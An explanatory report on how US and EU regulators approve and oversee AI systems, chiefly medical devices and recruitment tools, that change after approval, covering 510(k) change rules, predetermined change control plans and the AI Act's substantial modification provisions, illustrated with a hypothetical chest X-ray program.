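# Premarket approval and postmarket oversight of AI systems that keep learning

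## Why a system that keeps learning is hard to approve

Governments control the safety of many products in two stages. Premarket approval means any official or required assessment that a system must pass before sale or use. Postmarket oversight means monitoring, reporting, inspection and correction after the system is in use. This two-stage approach is harder to apply to software that contains artificial intelligence (AI), because developers can retrain it after the assessment and some software can retrain itself. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first AI-enabled device in 1995 and opened a public discussion of learning systems in 2019. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI, also has rules for systems that change after sale.

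An imaginary program reads chest X-rays and flags collapsed lungs. The FDA authorises it in January, after a test in which it found 90 of 100 collapsed lungs. In June the manufacturer retrains it on scans from the hospitals that bought it, and the new version finds 92 of the same 100. The January approval was based on a test of the old version, so it is unclear what that approval still certifies.

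An approval granted in January certifies the version tested in January. Some of the file still applies to the June version, such as the product's purpose and the manufacturer's procedures for collecting data and running tests. The central finding, which rests on the January test, does not, even if the June version scores higher. The June version may catch seven cases that the January version missed and miss five that it caught. The product would then be worse for patients like those five, and nothing in the January file would reveal it.

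US device law is poorly suited to a system that keeps learning. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. The FDA's April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, acknowledged that the traditional model of device regulation was not designed for adaptive AI.

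### What each stage can find out

A medical device reaches the US market by one of three main pathways. In a 510(k) notification, the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. A De Novo request is for a low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate, and a successful request creates a new category that later devices can use. Premarket approval in the FDA's narrow sense, written PMA here, is for high-risk devices and requires evidence of safety and effectiveness.

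Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's public list up to June 2026, of which 96.2% were 510(k) clearances, 2.5% De Novo grants and 1.3% PMAs. So for nearly all AI devices, the FDA originally found that the product was equivalent to an older one, which is a more modest finding than the word "approval" suggests.

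The EU counterpart is conformity assessment, in which either the provider or an outside body shows that a product meets the legal requirements. For medical devices above the lowest risk class, the outside body is a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to assess devices (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026, *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*). Many AI devices will also have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but a July 2026 law postponed those requirements for devices until August 2028.

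A great advantage of assessment before sale is that it can stop a bad product before it reaches patients. The assessor can compare the output with known answers, look for unrepresentative training data and refuse permission. However, the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II considers the FDA's initial review not very thorough. His *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (2026) cites a study of 903 authorised AI devices in which performance was reported by sex for fewer than a third and by age for under a quarter.

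Even a thorough review would leave gaps. An assessor can learn little from a test on scans from large teaching hospitals about how a system will perform at a small rural clinic with different patients, older scanners and nobody free to follow up an alert. Nor can an assessor test a version that does not exist yet. Price also reports that 43.4% of recalls of AI devices came within twelve months of clearance. Review had missed the problems behind these recalls, which were often faulty software, poor fit with clinical routine or performance below what the developer had shown.

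Postmarket oversight draws on real patients in real clinics, but the evidence comes late and often without the correct answer to compare it with. If the X-ray program misses a collapsed lung, its result looks exactly like a healthy patient's. The FDA's central database of device problems collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but someone has to recognise a failure before it can be reported. As Price points out, even a complete set of such reports would not measure how well a device performs overall. A program could go from detecting 90 cases in 100 to detecting 84, and months could pass without a single report.

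### Four situations that people confuse

People use the phrase "AI that changes after approval" for at least four different situations, and an assessor can do different things about each.

A locked system gives the same output for the same input until someone installs a new version, but its performance can still fall when the world around it changes. Drift is a change in performance or behaviour over time, whether it comes from the world, the system, or both. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (2026), a review by an expert group hosted by the UK medicines and devices regulator, distinguishes three statistical forms. In covariate drift, the inputs change, as when a hospital buys new scanners. In target drift, the condition becomes more or less common. In concept drift, the relation between the input and the correct answer changes, for instance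 because doctors redefine the disease.

Target drift can make a program's alerts less reliable even when the accuracy figures behind its approval still hold. Suppose the X-ray program detects 90% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have the condition, it raises 90 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so half of its alerts are right. If the hospital then starts to X-ray many more people, and only 20 in 1,000 have the condition, the program raises 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones for every 1,000 patients, so about 16% of its alerts are right. The code and both detection percentages are unchanged, but a radiologist who trusts an alert as much as before is now usually wrong. Price recounts that in 2020 the pandemic changed who was in hospital, and systems that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, became much worse.

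**A locked system that a new version replaces.** The June retraining is an example. The FDA discussion paper divides the process into learning, in which the algorithm works out how to change its behaviour from new data, and updating, in which the developer deploys the new version. The gap between these stages helps a regulator because the new version is fixed and has not been used on any patient, so people can test it and decide whether to release it.

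An adaptive system changes its behaviour after release by learning from new data, either automatically or through planned retraining. The X-ray program is therefore locked on any given day and adaptive over its lifetime. The FDA treats locked and adaptive as ends of a spectrum. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a device updated once a year or less often counts as primarily locked, while a device at the other end adapts continuously as it receives new data. Some writers use "adaptive" more narrowly. Price, for example, reserves it for systems that change their own parameters automatically.

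An automatic update is a change that software makes without a human reviewing the new version before release. The FDA also calls this continuous learning. In *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2023), Joshua Hatherley and Robert Sparrow, two philosophers who work on medical AI, list what can go wrong. In catastrophic forgetting, a system overwrites what it had learned earlier and its performance suddenly drops. An attacker who feeds bad data to a learning system can corrupt all its future outputs, whereas an attack on the inputs of a locked system corrupts only individual results.

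They also recall a program for predicting deaths from pneumonia that learned to rate asthmatic patients as low risk because of a true but misleading pattern in its training data. Researchers caught the error while the model was not yet guiding care, but a system that learns in use could acquire the same error while it is guiding care. According to Price, as of early 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that changes its own parameters automatically, so the evidence about such devices comes from known failure modes, not from a record of use in patients.

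Local adaptation changes a system differently for different sites or patients, instead of giving all of them the same update. It can happen automatically or with human involvement. A model tuned to one hospital's scanners and patients may work better there than a general one, but adapting locally turns one product into many. If 200 hospitals each retrain the X-ray program monthly, 2,400 versions come into use in a year under one approval.

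Local adaptation creates more versions to test and also leaves fewer cases for testing each one. If a hospital sees 50 collapsed lungs a month and its version's true detection rate is 90%, an estimate of that rate from one month's cases has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. If all 200 hospitals ran the same version, their 10,000 cases together would narrow the margin to well under one point.

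### The update problem

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen (2019) called the central difficulty the "update problem". Once a regulator has found a medical AI system safe and effective, it must decide whether to authorise only the version the manufacturer submitted or an algorithm that can keep learning. They observed that this question rarely arises with drugs and ordinary devices, which do not change themselves after approval.

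If the regulator authorises only the submitted version, patients lose the improvements that new data could bring, and the frozen model becomes less accurate as conditions change. Authorising the learning algorithm instead permits versions that nobody has examined and exposes patients to any risks that develop in them.

Babic and colleagues later argued that the choice between locked and adaptive systems does not address the central risks. These risks come from concept drift, covariate shift and the instability of the models themselves, and locking a model does not remove them. The group wanted regulators to put more effort into continuous monitoring and less into plans that describe future changes in advance.

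The sepsis predictors support the first half of the argument, since they failed without learning anything new. A lock guarantees only that the same input gets the same answer, and a manufacturer who offers it as a guarantee of safety is overselling it. The second half is weaker. Continuous monitoring catches a bad update only after it has been used on patients. It makes a wrong decision easier to correct, but somebody still has to decide which versions may reach patients.

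### When copies of one product part ways

Most of the debate after 2019 was about systems changing over time, which Hatherley and Sparrow call diachronic evolution. Copies of one system can also differ from each other at the same moment, at different sites or in different patients, which they call synchronic variation. They argue that the literature had underestimated this variation, and that it raises an ethical problem as well as an administrative one.

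Copies of the same product can learn differently, which is unfair to patients who get the worse copy. Two people with the same symptoms may go to two hospitals that use the same approved product. One hospital's copy has improved for years, while the other's has stalled or become biased against some of its patients, and in a bad case is effectively obsolete. Informed consent is also harder to obtain when the software helps deliver a treatment, as in robotic surgery. Standard product information may no longer describe the risks of the copy that will be used, and the manufacturer may be unable to provide anything more exact.

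One remedy is to keep all copies the same. Federated learning allows this without moving patient records. Each hospital trains the model on its own data, sends only the resulting changes to a central server, and receives one shared model. But many clinics can't afford the computing equipment, and an implanted device would have to send and receive updates, which exposes it to hackers.

A deeper objection to requiring identical copies is that a single model may suit the largest group of patients but serve smaller groups worse than a local version would. Local adaptation can even help groups that the original training data left out. A regulator who insists on identical copies is therefore also choosing who gets better care, and can't justify that choice by convenience alone.

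### Three basic answers

Regulators have responded to the update problem in three ways. The simplest is to forbid systems from learning while in use. China's National Medical Products Administration requires the algorithm to stay locked in practice, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked versions, as *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* reports.

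Regulators can also allow new versions but require a new approval for each important change. This is the ordinary rule in the United States, where such a change generally needs a new 510(k) or a supplement to the PMA, and in the EU, where a "substantial modification" under the AI Act can trigger a new conformity assessment. Freyer and colleagues write that the cost of repeated assessment leads many manufacturers to sell a static model in Europe. A rule that permits updates can therefore produce much the same frozen products as a ban on learning.

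The remaining option is to approve changes in advance. The FDA does this by authorising a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with the device. The plan lists future changes and how the manufacturer will test each one, so it can cover only changes the manufacturer can foresee.

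## Which changes require a new approval

Manufacturers change software too often for any regulator to re-examine a device after every bug fix. A law that requires a new approval for important changes therefore needs a test for which changes are important. In both the United States and the EU, the manufacturer usually applies that test first.

### The US tests

Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), the manufacturer of a device that reached the market through a 510(k) must submit a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. The manufacturer may not sell the changed device until the FDA clears it. The same rule generally applies to devices that entered through De Novo, so it covers nearly all AI devices on the US market.

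Most disputes are about the words "could" and "significantly". The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains that the effect can be positive or negative, so a manufacturer that retrains a model to improve patients' results significantly will probably need a new clearance. If the manufacturer's own risk assessment finds that a change could have a significant effect, the manufacturer must file even when every routine test goes as expected. An unexpected test result should make it reconsider a decision not to file.

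The FDA recommends working through a flowchart, which comes down to four questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device?
2. Does it only bring the device back to the specification that the FDA last cleared?
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared version does not already control, or call for a new or changed safeguard against such harm?
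4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance directly tied to the intended use?

A manufacturer that answers yes to question 1 or 2 normally records the change in its own files and goes ahead, but if it answers yes to question 3 or 4, it probably needs a new 510(k). In one FDA example, laboratory software cut off a specimen's number at an invalid character and could therefore attach results to the wrong patient. Fixing this needs no new 510(k), because the cleared specification already stated how to handle such characters. Adding a new measurement to a brain-activity monitor does need one, because an error in the new calculation could lead to a misdiagnosis.

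The June retraining of the imaginary X-ray program is harder to classify. The decision depends mainly on question 4, because the retraining is neither a security patch nor a repair. The new version finds more collapsed lungs overall but misses five in 100 that the old one caught. The flowchart has no numerical threshold for when such a shift becomes significant. The FDA also advises that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the performance claims stay the same. Retraining can change the answers for individual patients without changing any code, so it is unclear whether it counts as such a rewrite. A manufacturer that decides against filing must record the change, and the FDA may see that record only when an investigator asks for it.

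The manufacturer has to compare each new version with the one the FDA last cleared, not the one it replaces, so small changes are counted together. Suppose the X-ray program found 90 of every 100 cases when it was cleared, and each of six monthly updates makes it miss one more. Each update looks trivial compared with the version before it, but the sixth version finds only 84. Once the combined changes cross the threshold, the manufacturer should file for a new clearance.

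The test for PMA devices, in 21 CFR 814.39(a), is broader because it omits the word "significantly." According to the FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments*, the manufacturer needs approval of a supplement before any change that affects safety or effectiveness, unless the agency has allowed another kind of submission. Five newly missed patients in 100 would be hard to describe as no effect. But this stricter test rarely applies because few AI devices go through the PMA pathway.

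### What counts as a substantial modification in the EU

The AI Act's rules on changes apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that need an outside assessment under other EU safety laws, as many medical devices do. Others are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education or law enforcement.

Under Article 3(23), a change made after a system is on the market or in use is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment.

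Whether a change was foreseen matters much more under the EU test than under the American one. Under 807.81(a)(3), a significant change needs a new 510(k) even if the manufacturer expected it, unless the FDA has authorised a plan that covers it. Under the AI Act, a provider that included the same change in its first assessment may not need a new assessment.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to apply these provisions to real updates. CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or gave input to the paper's series. The paper suggests that a change affects compliance when it adds functions with new risks, or when it significantly alters performance, bias, robustness or how well people can interpret the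 output. Providers would have to consider changes outside the model too, because connecting a system to an outside tool, loosening a filter or reducing human oversight could each alter the risk.

The idea of reassessing a changed product comes from general EU product law. The Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on that law, allows a manufacturer to reuse tests and documents for anything the change does not affect. This reduces the work of a new assessment, but retraining a model can change so much of its behaviour that little of the old evidence still applies.

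Before deciding whether to release a new version, companies often give it to some users and compare the results with those of the current version. CERRE points out that such a trial could legally count as either development work or use of a modified system, and the latter might require a new assessment first. Article 60 allows trials of high-risk systems on real users, with a testing plan, official oversight and participants' informed consent.

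### The exemption for systems that continue to learn

For high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) does not count a change to the system or its performance as a substantial modification if the provider predetermined the change at the initial conformity assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Annex IV, point 2(f), requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical means that will keep the system compliant as it changes.

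The Act's preamble narrows this exemption a little. The European Commission's online text of *Recital 128* describes "learning" as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and exempts the resulting changes only if the conformity assessment examined them. Read strictly, that wording covers an X-ray program that adjusts itself from day to day, but not the June retraining, in which engineers built and installed a new version.

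The June version also excludes from the definition in Article 3(23) any change that the provider foresaw in the initial assessment, whether or not the system learns by itself. This exemption is more general than the one for automatic learning, and the Act states fewer conditions for it.

Neither allows unlimited changes to a system. CERRE interprets the exemption as covering only changes within the limits of the original risk assessment. Suppose a provider shows that its program remains safe as long as it detects between 88% and 95% of collapsed lungs. A fall to 89% would be a foreseen change, but a fall to 85% would be outside the assessment, even if the same learning process caused both.

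Who checks the provider's list of foreseen changes depends on the type of system. For a recruitment tool, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the same company predicts the changes, judges their risks and declares the result acceptable. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those for remote facial recognition, can currently involve a notified body. Medical devices get more outside scrutiny because a notified body normally takes part in their ordinary conformity assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, kept the AI requirements for devices within that assessment.

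The main difference from a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is that an EU provider that assesses its own system doesn't need an authority to approve its planned changes. The FDA reviews a PCCP as part of the marketing submission and can reject a vague list of changes or a weak way of testing them. Once the agency authorises a plan, it counts as a technological characteristic of the device, according to FDA training slides. In the EU, the exemption from a new conformity assessment applies if the provider has met the conditions. A public authority may first check whether it has during an inspection, after people have been using the changed system for months.

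### When someone else makes the change

The company that changes a system is often not the one that built it. Article 25 of the EU AI Act transfers the provider's duties to a customer or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system, if the system remains high-risk. The duties also transfer to anyone who gives a system that was not high-risk a high-risk purpose. For example, a firm that turns a general chat assistant into a tool that filters job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must carry out a conformity assessment.

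The original provider then loses that role for the modified system, but it still has to help. Under the 2026 amendment, this help can include technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The amendment also makes failure to cooperate punishable by a fine. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

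The new provider can't do much without this help, because it may know nothing about how the original provider trained the model. CERRE also finds no direct duty on a customer to tell the original provider about a modification, so the original provider could keep sending updates to a customer whose system no longer resembles the one it tested.

### The recruitment tool

CERRE's first example shows how quickly the definition becomes hard to apply. A retailer buys a high-risk system that has passed a conformity assessment for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs against a defined set of skills. Later the human resources department also uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, and feeds it performance reviews and attendance records that were not used in the original training or testing. The department then adds a function that analyses video recordings of candidates.

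In CERRE's example, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification, because the system has a new purpose, new data and a video function with its own risks. Unless the original assessment anticipated these changes, the retailer would become the provider and would have to assess the modified system. When CERRE changes only one element at a time, it is much less clear whether the modification is substantial.

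In one variant, the retailer does not change the software but uses it for every job it advertises. The system still ranks outside applicants, so its use stays within the recruitment category of Annex III. CERRE considers the case ambiguous and asks for guidance. The wording of the original purpose ought to count heavily, because an assessment for entry-level shop work provides no evidence that the scores are meaningful for accountants.

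In another variant, the department routinely retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, the same kind of data as before. Performance may still shift between groups. Suppose the tool used to shortlist 30% of qualified women and 30% of qualified men, and after retraining it shortlists 25% of the women and 35% of the men. If the two groups are equally large, the overall rate is still 30%, and a provider that checks only that figure will miss the change. The retraining should therefore count as foreseen only if the first assessment set limits for each group, and not merely because it announced annual retraining.

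The retailer could also use the vendor's controls to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This would change who gets interviews without changing the code or training data. The vendor can argue that it foresaw these adjustments because it built the controls, but that argument is convincing only for settings whose effects the vendor assessed. If the vendor tested cut-offs between 60 and 80 points but the interface accepts any number from 0 to 100, the retailer could choose an untested cut-off of 20 without doing anything forbidden.

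In the last variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose AI model underneath the tool with a newer one, and the accuracy of the predictions changes significantly. According to CERRE, the outcome again depends on what the initial assessment anticipated. Of the four variants, this one fits the exemption for learning systems least well, because the tool did not learn anything and the vendor replaced its main component. The vendor could have foreseen that it would change models one day, but it could hardly have assessed a model that did not yet exist. At most, it could have committed to tests that any replacement would have to pass.

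### Can a provider simply foresee everything?

All four variants depend on the first assessment, so a provider has a reason to write it broadly. The provider could describe the purpose as ranking applicants for any job, list every kind of retraining and reserve the right to replace the model. CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice, which also decides who in the supply chain must pay for later reassessments.

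This strategy is limited mainly by the evidence it requires. A provider that includes all jobs in the intended purpose must show that the system meets the high-risk requirements for all jobs. If it foresees a detection rate between 50% and 100%, it must show that the product is acceptable at 50%. Changes that go beyond the assessed risks still count as substantial modifications. The technical documentation lets an authority compare what the provider promised with what happened.

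How well these limits work depends on who reviews the assessment. A notified body can refuse to accept a list of changes that the tests do not support. For the recruitment tool, nobody outside the company has to read the list before release, so an overly broad assessment may go unchallenged until someone complains or an authority inspects it. Providers can most easily apply the exemption too broadly when they assess themselves, as they do for most of the uses in Annex III.

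A provider could also get around the rule by making a series of small updates. CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the definition of a substantial modification, which would suit the companies that contributed to its series. But it also suggests checking periodically whether many minor changes have added up to a substantial one. The FDA already expects manufacturers to make a similar comparison at every change. The EU could adopt the periodic check without adding much work, because providers would mostly need to keep the original test data and run the current version on them.

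### A permitted update that harms another system

CERRE's hospital example shows a problem that no single assessment can solve, however well it is drafted. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, with more cautious doses when system A rates the patient as high-risk. System C monitors patients on the ward for deterioration, with tighter alarm limits for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients, to spare nurses false alarms. System D uses system C's estimates to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

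The vendor of system A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, and its accuracy for elderly people improves. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But systems B and C now receive risk scores that mean something different from the scores used in their tests. System C may become worse even though nobody has changed it.

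Suppose the old version of system A overestimated the danger to elderly patients and rated a fit 80-year-old as high-risk, so system C monitored her closely. The new version correctly rates her as low-risk, and system C loosens her alarm limits. If system C's vendor tested those looser limits mainly on younger patients, who may deteriorate differently, the improvement to system A could make her alarm come too late.

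None of the four vendors has clearly made a substantial modification. The vendor of system A stayed within its declared plan, and the other three changed nothing. The US test has much the same gap. The FDA tells manufacturers to look for unintended consequences of a software change, but its questions cover only the manufacturer's own device.

CERRE leaves open how to apply the concept when the risk comes from several systems working together, and who should then be responsible. A new conformity assessment of system A would be a poor remedy, because system A works better than before. It would help more if its vendor announced the update in advance and the hospital ran the new scores through systems B and C before switching over. CERRE notes that the AI Act has hardly any procedures for such notices between companies.

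### When the EU rules apply

The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Parliament and the Council did not change the definition of substantial modification or the exemption for learning systems.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product laws already give equal protection, so that some AI Act duties can be reduced |
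| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under existing product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply |

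The AI Act still applies directly to medical devices, alongside device law. Machinery has moved to a group of products to which most of the Act does not apply, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law. The Commission may reduce duplicate duties for medical devices, but not those in Article 43, so it can't remove the rule on new assessments.

If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling further units under the old rules as long as the design stays the same. A significant change in design brings in all the high-risk requirements at once. A company with an X-ray program on sale in July 2028 would therefore have a strong reason not to improve it in September. It also could not easily argue that it had foreseen the improvement, because it would never have done an initial assessment under the AI Act. The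 transition thus encourages providers to freeze these older products, even though the exemption for learning systems makes freezing less necessary.

Providers also lack official examples of substantial modifications. According to CERRE, the Commission's AI Office was still developing its guidelines on the subject in June 2026. CERRE recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and do not qualify, as existing EU guidance on medical device software does. Until such lists exist, two careful providers could disagree about whether the same update qualifies.

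### Aviation starts with frozen models

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) have avoided much of this difficulty by concentrating so far on models that developers train and freeze before they enter operation. A later version is then a change to a certified design, and the regulator or an organisation it has approved can examine a model that does not change during use.

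The EU exemption for learning systems does not automatically cover aircraft, because civil aviation has its own safety law and most of the AI Act does not apply to it directly. The Commission must instead take the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules. The exemption in Article 43(4) is not among those requirements, so aviation rules would need their own provision before an aircraft system could keep learning under its original approval.

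Freezing a model works better in aviation than in hospitals. An engineer can specify in advance the runways, weather and altitudes in which a landing aid may operate, and a pilot can switch it off outside them. A hospital can't choose its patients in the same way, so a frozen model is more exposed to drift there. Freezing still ensures that someone can test the exact version that will fly. A provider relying on the EU's exemption for automatic learning can't promise this.

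## Approving future changes in advance

When the FDA authorises a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), it judges the planned changes and the tests that each one must pass, because the new versions of the device do not exist yet. The manufacturer later runs the tests and decides whether the results allow a release.

The manufacturer of the imaginary X-ray program would have submitted a plan in January for retraining the model on scans from its customers. The plan would state which scans to use for testing, how many collapsed lungs the new version must find and what to do if it finds too few. If the June version met those conditions, hospitals could have it that month.

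### From discussion paper to statute

The FDA proposed the idea for public comment in its 2019 discussion paper. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer does not need a new 510(k) or a PMA supplement for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has cleared or approved. The FDA may also set performance requirements for such changes and require notices if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

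Section 515C applies to all medical devices, not just those with AI. In a January 2025 webinar, FDA staff explained that the section took effect by itself, so the manufacturer of any device can already submit a plan (FDA, *Final Guidance*, 2025). Detailed advice exists mainly for AI. According to the FDA Law Blog (2025), the required contents of a plan hardly changed between the FDA's draft AI guidance of April 2023 and the final version of December 2024. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed final guidance for devices in general as planned work.

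The FDA reissued the AI guidance in August 2025, apparently more for political than technical reasons. The FDA Group (2025), in *RA/QA News Roll*, reported that the agency removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The December text had cited the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, partly for a list of patient characteristics, such as disability and national origin, that manufacturers should consider when checking whether their data represent the patients. The core of the guidance seems to have survived. Two lawyers, Brown and Szewczyk (2025), write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the new version still covers the contents of a plan and the FDA's review of it, with a decision flowchart and example scenarios.

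### Listing the changes

A plan consists of three documents. In the first, the Description of Modifications, the manufacturer lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. "Improve the model" would be far too vague, but the manufacturer of the X-ray program could list retraining it on new chest X-rays of adults from the same types of scanner, so that it detects at least 92% of collapsed lungs with no more false alerts than before.

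The guidance covers three types of change that may be suitable. A manufacturer can plan to improve performance by retraining on new data from the same kind of patient and signal. It can plan for the device to accept new inputs, such as scans from another make of machine, or a limited new item such as the patient's age. It can also plan certain changes in use, such as supporting a group of patients who were always in the device's approved population but for whom there was too little data.

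For each change, the manufacturer must also state whether software will install it automatically or a person will take part, whether every copy of the device will get the same update, and how often updates will come. These details determine how much time people have to find a mistake before an update reaches patients.

### Making and testing each change

The second document, the Modification Protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will build, test and release each change. Its four parts cover data, retraining, performance tests and updates.

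The part on data must separate three collections. Developers use training data to build a model and tuning data to choose between candidate models, but they must not use test data for development at all. The FDA also wants test data to come from several sites, generally different from those that supplied the training data. Otherwise the X-ray program might score well because it had learned one hospital's habits, such as how it positions very sick patients.

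The manufacturer must also define the reference standard, which is how it establishes the correct answer for each case. For a collapsed lung, this could be the agreement of three radiologists. The choice can greatly change the measured performance, because a program that agrees with one hurried radiologist may disagree with three careful ones. The protocol should explain how newer data will replace older data. If the manufacturer plans to use the same test scans for several updates, it needs safeguards against gradually fitting the model to those scans.

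In the part on retraining, the manufacturer identifies which pieces of the software may change and what will trigger retraining, which could be a date, a certain amount of new data or a sign of drift. Changes to the model's architecture, such as the number of layers in a neural network, need their own justification.

The part on performance tests fixes the measures, statistical methods and acceptance criteria before anyone has seen a result. This stops a manufacturer from testing a disappointing update in many ways and reporting only the one that looks good. The manufacturer has to compare the new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The FDA also asks how the manufacturer will test high-risk groups of patients separately, and how the tests will show that a gain in one respect, such as finding more disease, has not caused an unacceptable loss in another, such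 as more false alarms.

The manufacturer must promise in the protocol to record any failure it can't resolve and to withhold the change. It may repeat the test if it investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable when, say, a technician has loaded the wrong files. But the manufacturer makes this diagnosis itself and wants to release the update, so a careful reviewer would ask it to specify in advance which faults justify a second attempt.

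The last part covers installation, information for users and monitoring afterwards. The FDA suggests practical questions, such as whether users can decline an update and whether the manufacturer can return devices to the previous version. Another is whether the manufacturer, if it still has data from earlier patients, will run them through the new version and tell somebody when the result changes in a way that matters. A patient would want to know, for example, if the January version classified their X-ray as normal but the June version detected a collapsed lung in the same image.

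When a plan contains several changes, the FDA suggests a table that links each one to its own methods for all four parts. The table makes gaps easy to spot, such as when a manufacturer has good methods for retraining on new scans but no suitable test for a new make of scanner.

### Assessing the combined effect

In the third document, the Impact Assessment, the manufacturer compares the original device with versions that each contain only one of the changes. It sets out the benefits and risks, including unintended bias, and explains how the planned tests control those risks. The manufacturer must also consider how one change affects another and the combined effect of all of them.

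Two changes that are each safe on their own can be harmful together. Suppose the X-ray plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model and to add support for portable X-ray machines. Retraining might improve results on ordinary scans, and the original model might work well on portable ones. But if retraining makes the model rely on fine detail that portable machines blur, the retrained model could miss collapsed lungs in the patients who are too ill to leave their beds. A manufacturer that tested the two changes only separately would not find this problem.

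The assessment also has to cover the device's other functions and any hardware that the software controls. It is still a forecast, because the manufacturer writes it before building the new versions. It is useful mainly because the manufacturer has to look for bad combinations while it can still add tests for them.

### What the FDA no longer sees

To authorise a plan, the FDA must find that the device with each listed change would meet the standard for any new device. For a 510(k), that standard is substantial equivalence. Reviewers and manufacturers can revise a plan during the review. If they can't resolve its problems, the agency may authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan.

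A plan leaves the FDA with much less to do after authorisation. Without one, the manufacturer would send the agency its test results for a significant change, and the agency could disagree with them. Under a plan, the manufacturer produces the same information but keeps it in its own records. If it later submits the device again for another reason, it must summarise the changes it has made, but the FDA does not intend to reassess whether they were adequate.

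The FDA has therefore checked the method but not the result, which depends heavily on whether the manufacturer follows its own procedures. US law requires device makers to have a quality system, meaning documented procedures for designing, changing and producing their devices. In a PMA application, the FDA must refuse the plan if it finds that the manufacturer's methods or controls do not meet the quality rules. The safeguard is weaker in a 510(k), the route nearly all AI devices take, where the FDA may withhold clearance only if a failure to meet those rules is substantially likely to create a serious risk to health.

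Section 515C does prevent one manufacturer's unreviewed changes from becoming the standard for a whole class of devices through competitors' 510(k)s. A competitor that uses a device with a plan as its predicate must compare its product with the version that the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. An updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

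The FDA also recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the test methods and the performance each change must reach, without revealing trade secrets. The label should state that the device has a plan. After each update, the label should describe what has changed and how the current version performs, but not changes the manufacturer has yet to make.

### One change, three outcomes

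For each change, a manufacturer with an authorised plan has to check whether the plan lists the change and whether the change followed the planned methods and met the performance targets.

If the plan lists a change and the new version passes every planned test, the manufacturer records the change in its quality system and releases it. The X-ray program's retrained June version would be released this way if it met both conditions.

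If the plan does not list the change, the ordinary rules for changed devices apply, so a significant change needs a new submission.

A manufacturer may need a new submission for a change listed in its plan if it doesn't carry out the change as written. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. It needs a new submission, even if the new model is excellent, because the FDA never agreed to that way of measuring it.

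A manufacturer in that position will find it hard to argue that its change was insignificant. Plans are only for changes that would generally need a new submission, so by listing the change, the manufacturer has more or less conceded that it is significant. The FDA accepts that there may be exceptions and encourages manufacturers to discuss them with the agency.

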